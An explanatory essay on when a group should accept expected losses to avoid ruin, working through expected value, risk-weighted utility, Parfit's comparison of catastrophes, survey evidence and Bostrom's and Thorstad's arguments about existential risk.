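# Ruin and setbacks: when avoiding existential catastrophe justifies expected losses

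## What it means to accept an expected loss to avoid ruin

In decision theory and insurance, ruin is a loss from which the victim can never recover. The usual examples are a gambler who has lost everything and cannot keep betting, and a species that goes extinct. A loss from which the victim can recover, however large, is a setback. Many people think ruin calls for special caution, and that a group may reasonably give up something it could expect to keep in order to make its own ruin less likely. Whether they are right depends on what the group stands to lose and how it ought to choose under uncertainty.

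Suppose a group must decide whether to sacrifice two years' worth of its welfare for a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of its ruin. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the group would have survived without the safeguard and will have given up that welfare for nothing.

Call the value of the future that the group would lose through ruin its stake, V, and count V in years of welfare at the present level. Let L be the sure loss that the safeguard imposes and d the amount by which it cuts the chance of ruin. If the chance of ruin is p without the safeguard, the group can expect (1 − p)V without it and (1 − p + d)V − L with it. The difference is dV − L. The safeguard is therefore worth its price when

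L < d × V.

Here L is 2 and d is 0.01. If the group has only 50 years of welfare ahead of it, the safeguard saves half a year in expectation and gives up two, so it fails. If the group has 10,000 years ahead, the safeguard saves 100 years in expectation and passes. It breaks even at 200 years. Two people can therefore agree on L and d but disagree about the safeguard, because one expects a much longer future or counts more people's welfare in it.

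The value of d is often harder to estimate than the example suggests, because there are no past human extinctions to count. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) takes the relevant probability to be roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In that sense, an empty cave is unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. Bostrom adds that the assessment of a small risk may itself contain a mistake. Suppose a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but the study has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure. This is a good reason not to round small risks down to zero, but a weaker reason to buy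 any particular safeguard, because the estimate of how much the safeguard helps may also contain a mistake.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "ruin" entered this subject through games of chance. In 1656 Blaise Pascal posed a problem to Pierre Fermat about two players who start with twelve tokens each and hand them over one at a time, depending on the throw of three dice, until one player holds them all. Christiaan Huygens included it among the exercises in his book on games of chance, and according to Leiden University it later became known as the Gambler's Ruin. In *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, 42 outcomes of the dice move a token, of which 15 favor one player and 27 favor the other. That 9 to 5 advantage on each token makes the odds about 1,157 to 1 that the disadvantaged player will be the one to go broke.

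Insurance mathematicians treated the insurer like a gambler who could go broke, and asked how likely claims were to exhaust its reserves. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply the insurance term "ruin" to public policy, distinguishing irreversible ruin from recoverable harm.

Philosophers came to the subject by thinking about the value of the future. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history. Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" for a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early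 or suffer "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of most of its potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why extinction alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end can count as a catastrophe. Some outcomes that leave people alive also seem about as bad as extinction. The survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. An existential catastrophe is thus the ruin of humanity as a whole, but smaller groups can suffer ruin too.

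### Expected value, utility and aversion to risk

The break-even rule compares the expected values of options. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an option with a 99% chance of yielding 100 and a 1% chance of yielding nothing has an expected value of 99.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that this figure, when it counts only money, is a poor guide to choice. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of that paper, imagines a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that the poor man would still be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price.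 Both can be right if the same sum matters more to one of them than to the other. What each should look at is the utility of the money, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the purpose of choice. Expected utility follows the same recipe as expected value, with utilities in place of sums of money:

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o of the act A.

Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. This function is concave, meaning that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before. It therefore implies risk aversion, the preference for a surer prospect over a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. In Bernoulli's example, two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on an even bet. Each player's expected wealth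 stays at 100 ducats, but the expected utility of ending up with either 50 or 150 equals the utility of having √(50 × 150), or about 86.6, ducats for certain. Taking the bet is therefore as bad for each player as losing about 13.4 ducats.

The definition of utility matters a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, explains that the classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually mean strength of preference, which they infer from a person's choices between gambles. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to track which outcomes are objectively better.

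The same entry reviews two main arguments for maximizing expected utility. The first is that doing so very probably pays off over many similar and independent gambles, but this gives little support for doing so in a choice that a group will face only once. The second starts from axioms about rational preference and proves that anyone who obeys them chooses as if to maximize expected utility. This argument does not require repeated gambles, but its strength depends on how plausible the axioms are.

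### Three senses of accepting an expected loss

The claim that a group should accept an expected loss to avoid ruin can mean three different things. They are easy to confuse because each can lead the group to buy the same safeguard.

The expected loss may be a loss in present welfare but a gain in total value. With the safeguard, when V is 10,000, the people alive now give up two years' worth of welfare, and the group as a whole gains 98 years in expectation. Justifying this requires no aversion to risk. Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk has the same form, and assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one and that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs. Given those assumptions and a very long future, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction passes the plain break-even rule. Someone can reject this conclusion without appealing to attitudes to risk,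 by disputing the size of V or d or by denying that the welfare of future people counts in this way.

They may instead mean a loss in expected value that is a gain in expected utility, because utility is concave. Compare a sure 98.5 with a 99% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 99. But if utility is the square root of the amount, the sure amount has the higher expected utility, 9.925 against 0.99 × 10, or 9.900. The last 1.5 units add only 0.075 to utility, and a 99% chance of gaining that is not worth a 1% chance of losing the other 9.925. Someone with this utility function would prefer any sure amount above 98.01 to the gamble, and so would give up as much as 1.99 units to remove a risk that lowers expected value by only 1.

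Buying ordinary insurance is an example of accepting an expected loss to avoid ruin. The economist Lengwiler traces the demand for insurance to the combination of expected utility with decreasing marginal utility. Bernoulli gives the example of a merchant in St Petersburg waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles. The cheapest insurance costs 800 rubles, so buying it lowers his expected wealth by 300. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and carry the risk himself if he has more. An insurer with a fortune above about 14,243 rubles would benefit from selling him the policy.

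If the 1% is the only risk the group faces and utility is the square root of total welfare, the break-even stake for the safeguard falls from 200 years to about 100. A stake of 50 years would still be too small to justify the safeguard. A more sharply curved utility function would lower the break-even stake further.

Whether the curve should be concave at all is a harder question when the units are welfare. Money has diminishing utility because a rich person gets less good out of another ducat than a poor one does. A year of welfare already measures the good that people get, so that reason doesn't apply. Anyone who applies a concave curve to welfare has to explain why the ten-thousandth good year adds less value than the first. A total utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so the curve is a straight line, and maximizing expected utility is the same as maximizing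 expected value. If utility only represents preferences, a concave curve shows that the group prefers the sure thing, but not that it should.

In the remaining sense, a group accepts a loss in both expected value and expected utility because its rule of choice gives ruin extra weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), introduces the idea with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one guaranteed cup to a coin flip between no cups and two. The first values the second cup less because they cannot tolerate more than one. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but is very reluctant to risk a guaranteed cup.

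The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a rule for the second drinker. When there are only two possible outcomes, the value of an option is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that sets how much weight that probability receives. If r(p) is just p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², a chance of improvement counts for less than its probability, and the worst case counts for more. Take utility to be a straight line, so that 100 is worth exactly 100. The gamble then scores 0.99² × 100, or 98.01, and the chooser takes the sure 98.5.

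| How the chooser scores the options | Sure 98.5 | 99% chance of 100, otherwise nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 98.5 | 99 |
| Expected square-root utility | 9.925 | 9.900 |
| Risk-weighted value with r(p) = p² | 98.5 | 98.01 |

The score of 98.01 is also the sure amount at which the square-root chooser was indifferent, so this choice alone cannot distinguish a concave utility function from extra weight on bad outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that can. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.10 × u($5 million) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. Maximizing expected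 utility therefore cannot produce both preferences, however concave the utility function, but a risk-weighted rule can.

Such rules break the axiom of independence, under which someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect. Critics argue that people who break the axiom will make plans they later refuse to carry out, and will sometimes turn down free information. Defenders have answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the matter open. Taleb and colleagues go much further than Buchak and treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that no finite gain can make up for a risk of it.

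Most disputes about ruin depend on which of these three senses the parties have in mind. Calling Bostrom too afraid of risk doesn't answer his argument, because someone with no aversion to risk could accept it. Nor does it help to tell Taleb and colleagues that a group facing ruin has only 50 good years ahead of it, because if ruin is an infinite loss, the length of the future doesn't affect the conclusion.

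## How to tell a setback from ruin

A ruined group is in what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a process cannot leave once it has entered. In the dice game that Pascal posed to Fermat, a player with no tokens is ruined, because a player needs tokens to win any back. A player with one token left has suffered only a setback, because they can still win the game.

Whether a state is absorbing depends on whose state it is. A gambler who has lost everything can't keep playing, but Taleb and colleagues point out that the gambler can work and earn more money. The loss is therefore ruin within the game but only a setback in the gambler's life. Similarly, an epidemic can wipe out a people while the species recovers, so a claim of ruin is unclear unless it specifies the group.

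The speaker also needs some idea of what it takes for the group to continue. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a new species, the old one would be gone for good. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as humans are. A permanent loss is ruin only if it takes away all or nearly all of the group's future. A nation that loses a cathedral in a fire will never get the original back, but the nation carries on.

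### Which differences between harm and ruin matter

Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm from ruin in a table of twelve contrasts. One column describes risks that suit standard risk management, and the other describes risks that they think call for precaution. The third column below, which is not in the original, shows whether each contrast defines ruin, only tends to accompany it, or recommends a way of dealing with it.

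| Standard risk management | Precautionary approach | Relation to ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Irreversible | Defines it |
| Variations | Ruin | Defines it |
| Localized harm | Systemic ruin | Often accompanies it |
| Independent factors | Interconnected factors | Often accompanies it |
| Thin tails | Fat tails | Often accompanies it |
| Convergent probabilities | Divergent probabilities | Often accompanies it |
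| Bottom-up tinkering | Top-down engineering | Often accompanies it |
| Evolved | Human-made | Often accompanies it |
| Nuanced cost-benefit analysis | Avoid at all costs | Recommends a response |
| Evidence-based | Precautionary | Recommends a response |
| Statistical | Fragility-based | Recommends a method |
| Statistical and probabilistic | Non-statistical | Recommends a method |

The tails in the table are the extremes of a probability distribution. When tails are thin, no single case makes up much of the total. Body weight is an example, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Fat tails allow one case to dominate, as when one person owns more than the poorest two billion. Taleb and colleagues connect fat tails to interdependence. Small, independent shocks in many places largely average out, but if the places depend on one another, a shock in one can spread to the rest and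 do far more damage than anything in the past record.

Interdependence makes ruin more likely, but a group can have either without the other. Taleb and colleagues use the 2008 financial crash as their example of a shock that spread through a connected system, but the world economy recovered. In the Gambler's Ruin, the throws are independent and each moves at most one token, yet one of the players still goes broke. Ruin can also have natural causes, as in the mass extinctions that Taleb and colleagues attribute to meteorites and volcanoes.

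Connections between places matter mostly because they affect the chance of recovery. A town that floods can get food and builders from towns that stayed dry, but if the same disaster strikes every town, nobody is left to send help.

Taleb and colleagues also propose measuring harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. On this measure, a shallow loss that goes on for centuries can be worse than a deep one that people repair in a decade. The measure also explains why killing everyone is much more than ten times as bad as killing a tenth of the population, since the survivors of the smaller disaster can rebuild. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely harmful. Without that assumption, a group that is ruined loses its stake, V, which may be very large but is finite.

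### The chance of recovery

When a catastrophe strikes, nobody knows for certain whether the group will recover. Let r be the chance that it does. Let I be the immediate damage and D the welfare that the group can expect to lose to delay while it rebuilds. The expected cost of the catastrophe is then roughly

C = I + D + (1 − r)V.

Suppose a catastrophe destroys five years' worth of a group's welfare at once and another 20 during rebuilding, and leaves a 95% chance of recovery. If the group's stake is 10,000 years, it loses 525 years in expectation, and 500 of those come from the 5% chance that it never recovers. The expected loss is about 5% of the loss from extinction, even though most people would call this catastrophe a setback and would probably turn out to be right. If the stake is only 100 years, the expected loss is 30 years, and 25 of those come from the immediate damage and the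 delay.

A group can therefore reduce its risk of ruin without preventing any catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the catastrophe just described, and that stores of seed and tools would raise the chance of recovery from 95% to 97%. The stores cut the overall chance of ruin by 0.2 percentage points. With a stake of 10,000 years, they are worth up to 20 years of welfare.

The length of a collapse is separate from the chance of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization might fail, makes this distinction for societies whose capacities stay reduced for centuries while recovery remains possible. Such a long collapse raises D, but it lowers r only if the wait is itself dangerous. To count as recovered in that analysis, a society must preserve or regain the capacities that a viable human civilization needs, but it need not bring back today's institutions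 or technologies.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The best-known argument about setbacks and ruin is Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because of the length and quality of the history that extinction would prevent. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and he noted that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. A classical utilitarian will count the happiness of all the people who could live in that time, but Parfit also cared about what they might achieve. According to Coghlan's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* (2014), his main reason was his hope for progress in ethics, which he thought religion had held back and which could still advance further than any other subject. Coghlan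 finds this too narrow and adds science, art, and the human capacity to care morally for one another. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit without adding up welfare at all.

Parfit's verdict also depends on the survivors' prospects. Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, spells out the assumption when he retells the comparison: after the 99% war, civilization could be rebuilt and probably would be. The formula for the cost of a catastrophe shows how much depends on this. Split the stake into N, the value of the lives of everyone now alive, and F, the value of the future beyond them. Leaving delay aside, the gap between peace and the 99% war is

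0.99N + (1 − r)F,

and the gap between the two wars is

0.01N + rF.

The gap between the two wars is greater than the gap between peace and the 99% war when (2r − 1)F is more than 0.98N. If r, the chance of recovery, is 95%, this holds when the future is worth over about 9% more than the lives of the people now alive. If r is 50% or less, it never holds, however long and good the future might be, because the 99% war already removes at least half of the future's expected value. For the gap between the wars to be "very much greater", as Parfit wrote, recovery has to be quite likely. When F is very large, that gap is about 19 times the other at r = 95%, but only about one and a half times at r = 60%.

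Someone who gives no weight to future people sets F at zero. The gap between peace and the 99% war is then 99 times the gap between the 99% war and the 100% war. Parfit expected most people to agree, for whatever reason, that the first gap is greater.

### Whether people agree with Parfit

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested that prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations of its own, and his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll of the smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80% of people, which made recovery more plausible.

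Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and 100% dying. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Participants who chose the second gap were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. The last described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would enjoy unless it went extinct. The table gives the share of people in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

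| Version of the question | UK public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

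Parfit was right about the public's answer to the plain question. The British pattern largely held in the American and student replications, though the effect of sterilization in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The percentages exclude everyone who did not give the expected ranking, which was 17% of the British participants who answered the plain question but 34% of the students, so the students' figure of 37% is less reliable.

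Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. The sterilization and zebra versions give some support to the claim about immediate deaths, since both were meant to weaken sympathy for human victims. The reminder supports the claim about the long term. Some people may also have doubted that humanity would recover. The plain question doesn't specify whether it would, and anyone who thinks recovery is less likely than not should see the greater gap between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The version with the very good future removes that doubt by stating that humanity returns to its original size after the 80% catastrophe. It therefore changes both the value of the future and the chance of reaching it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

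The answers of the 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk show that the question detects a view relevant to what people do. But we can't tell from these answers whether the view led those people to their cause, because Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and groups where the view is common.

Schubert (2019), in a blog post also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, infers that lay opinions about extinction may be rather unstable. That seems fair, since a short reminder can double the share of people who agree with Parfit. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him, though this doesn't prove that more thought would persuade the others.

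Later surveys asked about extinction without comparing it with near-extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 69% and 66% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. Between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. So the long term does matter to many people when a list of reasons mentions it. But when Americans ranked eight issues for society to address, they placed extinction risk, on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

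### How likely recovery is

To recover from a global catastrophe, enough people must survive and their descendants must rebuild. The chance of recovery, r, is the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of rebuilding given survival. If survival is 99.9% likely and rebuilding is 90% likely, r is only about 90%.

The evidence is better on whether humanity would survive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez estimates how likely three catastrophes are to cause extinction within about a generation. She considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if half the population dies and infrastructure and climate are unharmed, very unlikely if 90% die amid major damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 survivors. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere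 between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Her argument depends heavily on two considerations. Leftover food and goods would give survivors one to ten years to learn to farm, fish or forage. Survivors would also live in many scattered groups, so a drought that killed one group would spare others. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the chance that all of them die out rises to 45%.

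This calculation relies heavily on the groups' chances of survival being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance that a single threat, such as a disease, kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% no matter how many groups there are. She thinks most threats to scattered survivors would be local, which is plausible for droughts and crop failures but less so for a long worldwide winter.

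The historical record is also mixed. Humans lived without modern technology for most of their past, but over 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they lacked the Inuit's hunting techniques. Rodriguez replies that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and that at least a tenth of them would still have what they needed to grow food after a collapse.

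Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent five to ten hours on one central part of it and drew on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. There isn't much else to draw on, because no university has a department for the subject, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Her estimates leave out the possibility that people survive for thousands of years without ever rebuilding.

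That possibility is central to *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015). Beckstead distinguishes level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which cause extinction. He judges that, for most kinds of catastrophe, the two pose roughly comparable risks to the long-term future. Some people who care about the very long-term future want to concentrate almost entirely on extinction, because they expect humanity to recover from anything less. Beckstead also guesses that recovery is much likelier than not, but he thinks level 1 events are far more probable than extinction, except possibly for risks from artificial intelligence. To illustrate with figures that are not Beckstead's, if a level 1 event is 20 times as likely as extinction and has a 5% chance of ending in permanent failure, the two contribute equally to the risk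 of losing the long-term future.

Beckstead doubts full recovery mainly because no one knows why modern progress happened. The historian David Christian told him in an interview that something like industrialization was almost inevitable once a species could pass on enough knowledge. In that case, survivors would probably industrialize again. Joel Mokyr, another historian he interviewed, thought it required an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere. If so, a catastrophe that destroyed the culture and institutions of science might end that kind of progress for good.

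We can't tell from past disasters whether humanity would fully recover from losing a large share of its population today. According to estimates Beckstead cites, the First World War, the Second World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed at most 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it struck before the period of rapid progress began. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone with hardly any experience of saplings. The sapling may survive losing 40% of its branches, but this person has little basis for saying that it will still grow into a great redwood.

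A catastrophe might also leave humanity better prepared, for example if survivors treated it as a warning and guarded against something worse. Beckstead doubts that the warning would help much with other kinds of risk. The 1918 pandemic gave people a reason to prepare for pandemics but did little to prepare them for nuclear weapons.

More recent work has not narrowed the uncertainty much. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) reviews the research and shows that the expected deaths from a nuclear war depend heavily on the climate model. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, while another expects less soot and a milder outcome. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates how civilizations collapse and recover over 1,000 years. A simulated civilization collapses as many as eight times if it recovers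 only a small part of its resources and uses them up quickly, but never if it recovers more and depletes them slowly. The modelers choose the recovery fraction themselves, so the simulations can show what would follow from good or bad recovery but not which to expect.

The evidence fairly strongly supports the claim that some people would survive most catastrophes, but it is a weak basis for any particular value of r. This matters a great deal when the stake is large, because lowering r from 99% to 90% makes the last term of the formula ten times bigger, and the present evidence is too weak to distinguish reliably between those two values.

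### Hard cases

**Permanent stagnation.** Suppose the survivors of a catastrophe rebuild today's standard of living but never advance beyond it. By one standard this is a setback, because they have recovered what they lost. Beckstead counts it as a possible failure to realize humanity's long-term potential, because such a civilization might never develop the technology to settle space. The disagreement is about what the future would otherwise have held. The stagnant civilization may lose very little of V if V is 10,000 years at the present level, but it loses nearly everything if V includes a far larger and happier population across many planets. Survivors who remain at subsistence level forever are a clearer case of ruin, but they too keep some part of V, so the formula should count only the part they lose.

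**A lasting tyranny.** Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. This state isn't strictly absorbing, because people can still leave it. Yet the takeover destroys about 99% of the difference in value between a free future and a tyrannical one, and calling it a setback because of the remaining 1% would be odd. The 1% is the chance that the regime ever falls. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each year would be far less bad, since the chance of it falling within 500 years would be over 99%.

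The case is a problem for definitions of existential catastrophe that refer to lost potential. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship leaves it intact, because a revolution could still succeed. Greaves adds that even extinction might not make any future strictly impossible, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. An absorbing state is therefore an idealization, and in practice ruin means a state from which the chance of recovery is negligible.

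Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that "large" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. If we use the 50% threshold and consider only the chance of non-recovery, a catastrophe is existential when its chance of recovery is below 50%. The catastrophe with a 95% chance of recovery doesn't qualify, even though it could mean losing 500 years of welfare. A threshold like this helps classify events, but a group deciding how much to spend on preventing one needs to know the full loss.

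Another approach is to judge an event only by what it actually leads to. Greaves points out that helping someone across a road might then count as an existential catastrophe, if it set off a chain of events that ended in permanent tyranny a century later. Definitions based on expected value avoid this, but they need care when people don't know their own situation. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made its rule permanent, and people learn this only years later. The discovery makes their expectations much worse, so on a simple version of the definition, the discovery would itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, so she considers what the discovery would cause, not what it would reveal. People living under such a regime might reasonably go on believing that they had suffered a setback.

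**Brief but enormous suffering.** In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If there are enough victims, this destroys as much value as extinction. Greaves suggests that a definition of existential catastrophe could exclude this case by requiring permanence. By the test of recoverability it is a setback, because the chance of recovery is 100%, but the immediate loss is greater than V. A setback can therefore be worse than ruin, although Greaves considers this example unrealistic.

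**The loss of one culture.** ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. This was ruin for any people who never recovered, but a setback for the species. A culture can also end while many of its members live, if their children grow up with another language and other customs. That is ruin if the named group is defined by its way of life, but not if it is defined by descent. Either way, those who share Coghlan's view that cultural diversity is valuable in itself would consider it a permanent loss to humanity.

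**A setback can make later ruin more likely.** A second catastrophe might destroy a group before it has rebuilt from the first. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Beckstead calls one version of this a "risky stall", in which scientific progress stops for a long time and leaves humanity vulnerable.

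If natural dangers were the only threat, a short stall would be fairly safe. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or at most about 0.1% over 1,000 years. One critic objects that this estimate ignores how fragile modern civilization is. Beckstead worries more about weapons that people could still use after they had stopped inventing new ones. If such weapons added a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction each year, a century-long stall would add about 5% to the risk. Any estimate of the chance of recovery has to account for this danger. A group with a 99% chance of being able to rebuild, but a 5% chance of dying out before it finishes, has about a 94% chance of recovery.

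## What a total utilitarian would pay to avoid ruin

A total utilitarian counts everyone who will ever live, so the stake V in the break-even rule includes people who won't be born for millions of years. Because V is so large, total utilitarians can look extremely averse to ruin even if they are neutral about risk. They would accept an even bet that risks a million lives to save slightly more than a million, yet they might ask the present generation to give up most of its welfare for a minute cut in the chance of extinction.

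### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave a well-known argument for this view. It has five premises:

1. With advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live in the part of the universe that humanity can reach.
2. Their lives would be worth living.
3. The value of these lives adds up, and a good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it.
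4. Settling space later loses only the lives that people would have lived in the meantime, but extinction loses all of them.
5. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

To support the first premise, Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If computers could simulate human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second. He doesn't insist on either number, because the argument holds as long as they are huge.

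The last two premises lead Bostrom to conclude that lowering the risk of extinction can justify a long delay, although the first three seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. Extinction is ruin, but delay is a setback, because a civilization that starts late can still use the billions of years that remain. Suppose the future would last a billion years, with each year worth about the same. If a delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, then V in the break-even rule is a billion years and d is 0.01, so it is worth accepting a delay of up to about ten million years.

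Realistic delays are far shorter, so a tiny reduction in risk can justify them. A ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 million. But a delay can also raise the risk, for example by postponing a technology that would protect people from natural dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an upper bound on natural extinction risk from other researchers that comes to about 1 in 87,000 over ten years. At that level, the added risk could do over a thousand times as much expected harm as the lost time. Bostrom's argument therefore favors the safest option, which may or may not mean going slowly.

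Total utilitarianism also implies that the present generation should accept almost any sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction. If 10²³ people are alive at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, about 10³⁰ people will live in all. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves ten billion of those lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. On these figures, a total utilitarian should be willing to trade as much welfare as everyone now alive will ever have for that reduction, as long as the sacrifice doesn't itself endanger the species.

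Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians can replace the instruction to maximize expected utility with a simpler one, "Minimize existential risk!" Elsewhere he calls the rule maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom points out that the argument also works for someone who values relationships, noble character or beauty, provided that a significant part of what they value adds up across people. The argument is more sensitive to its premise about time. He thinks the conclusion could hold with some discounting of later goods, but at a constant 1% per year, even an endless future at today's level would be worth only about 100 years at that level. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because they think a pain is equally bad whenever it occurs. But a constant risk of extinction reduces V in the same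 way, and they can't dismiss this effect on moral grounds.

### How later risk shrinks the stake

The figure of ten million years assumes that humanity will have a billion good years if it survives the present dangers. Thorstad examines what happens if the dangers continue. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. (In this section r is a risk, not a chance of recovery.) Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The value of the future is therefore

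V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for what follows, or v/r altogether. The action therefore gains

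fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from a given proportional cut in this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls by two percentage points and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v, or ten years of humanity's welfare. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

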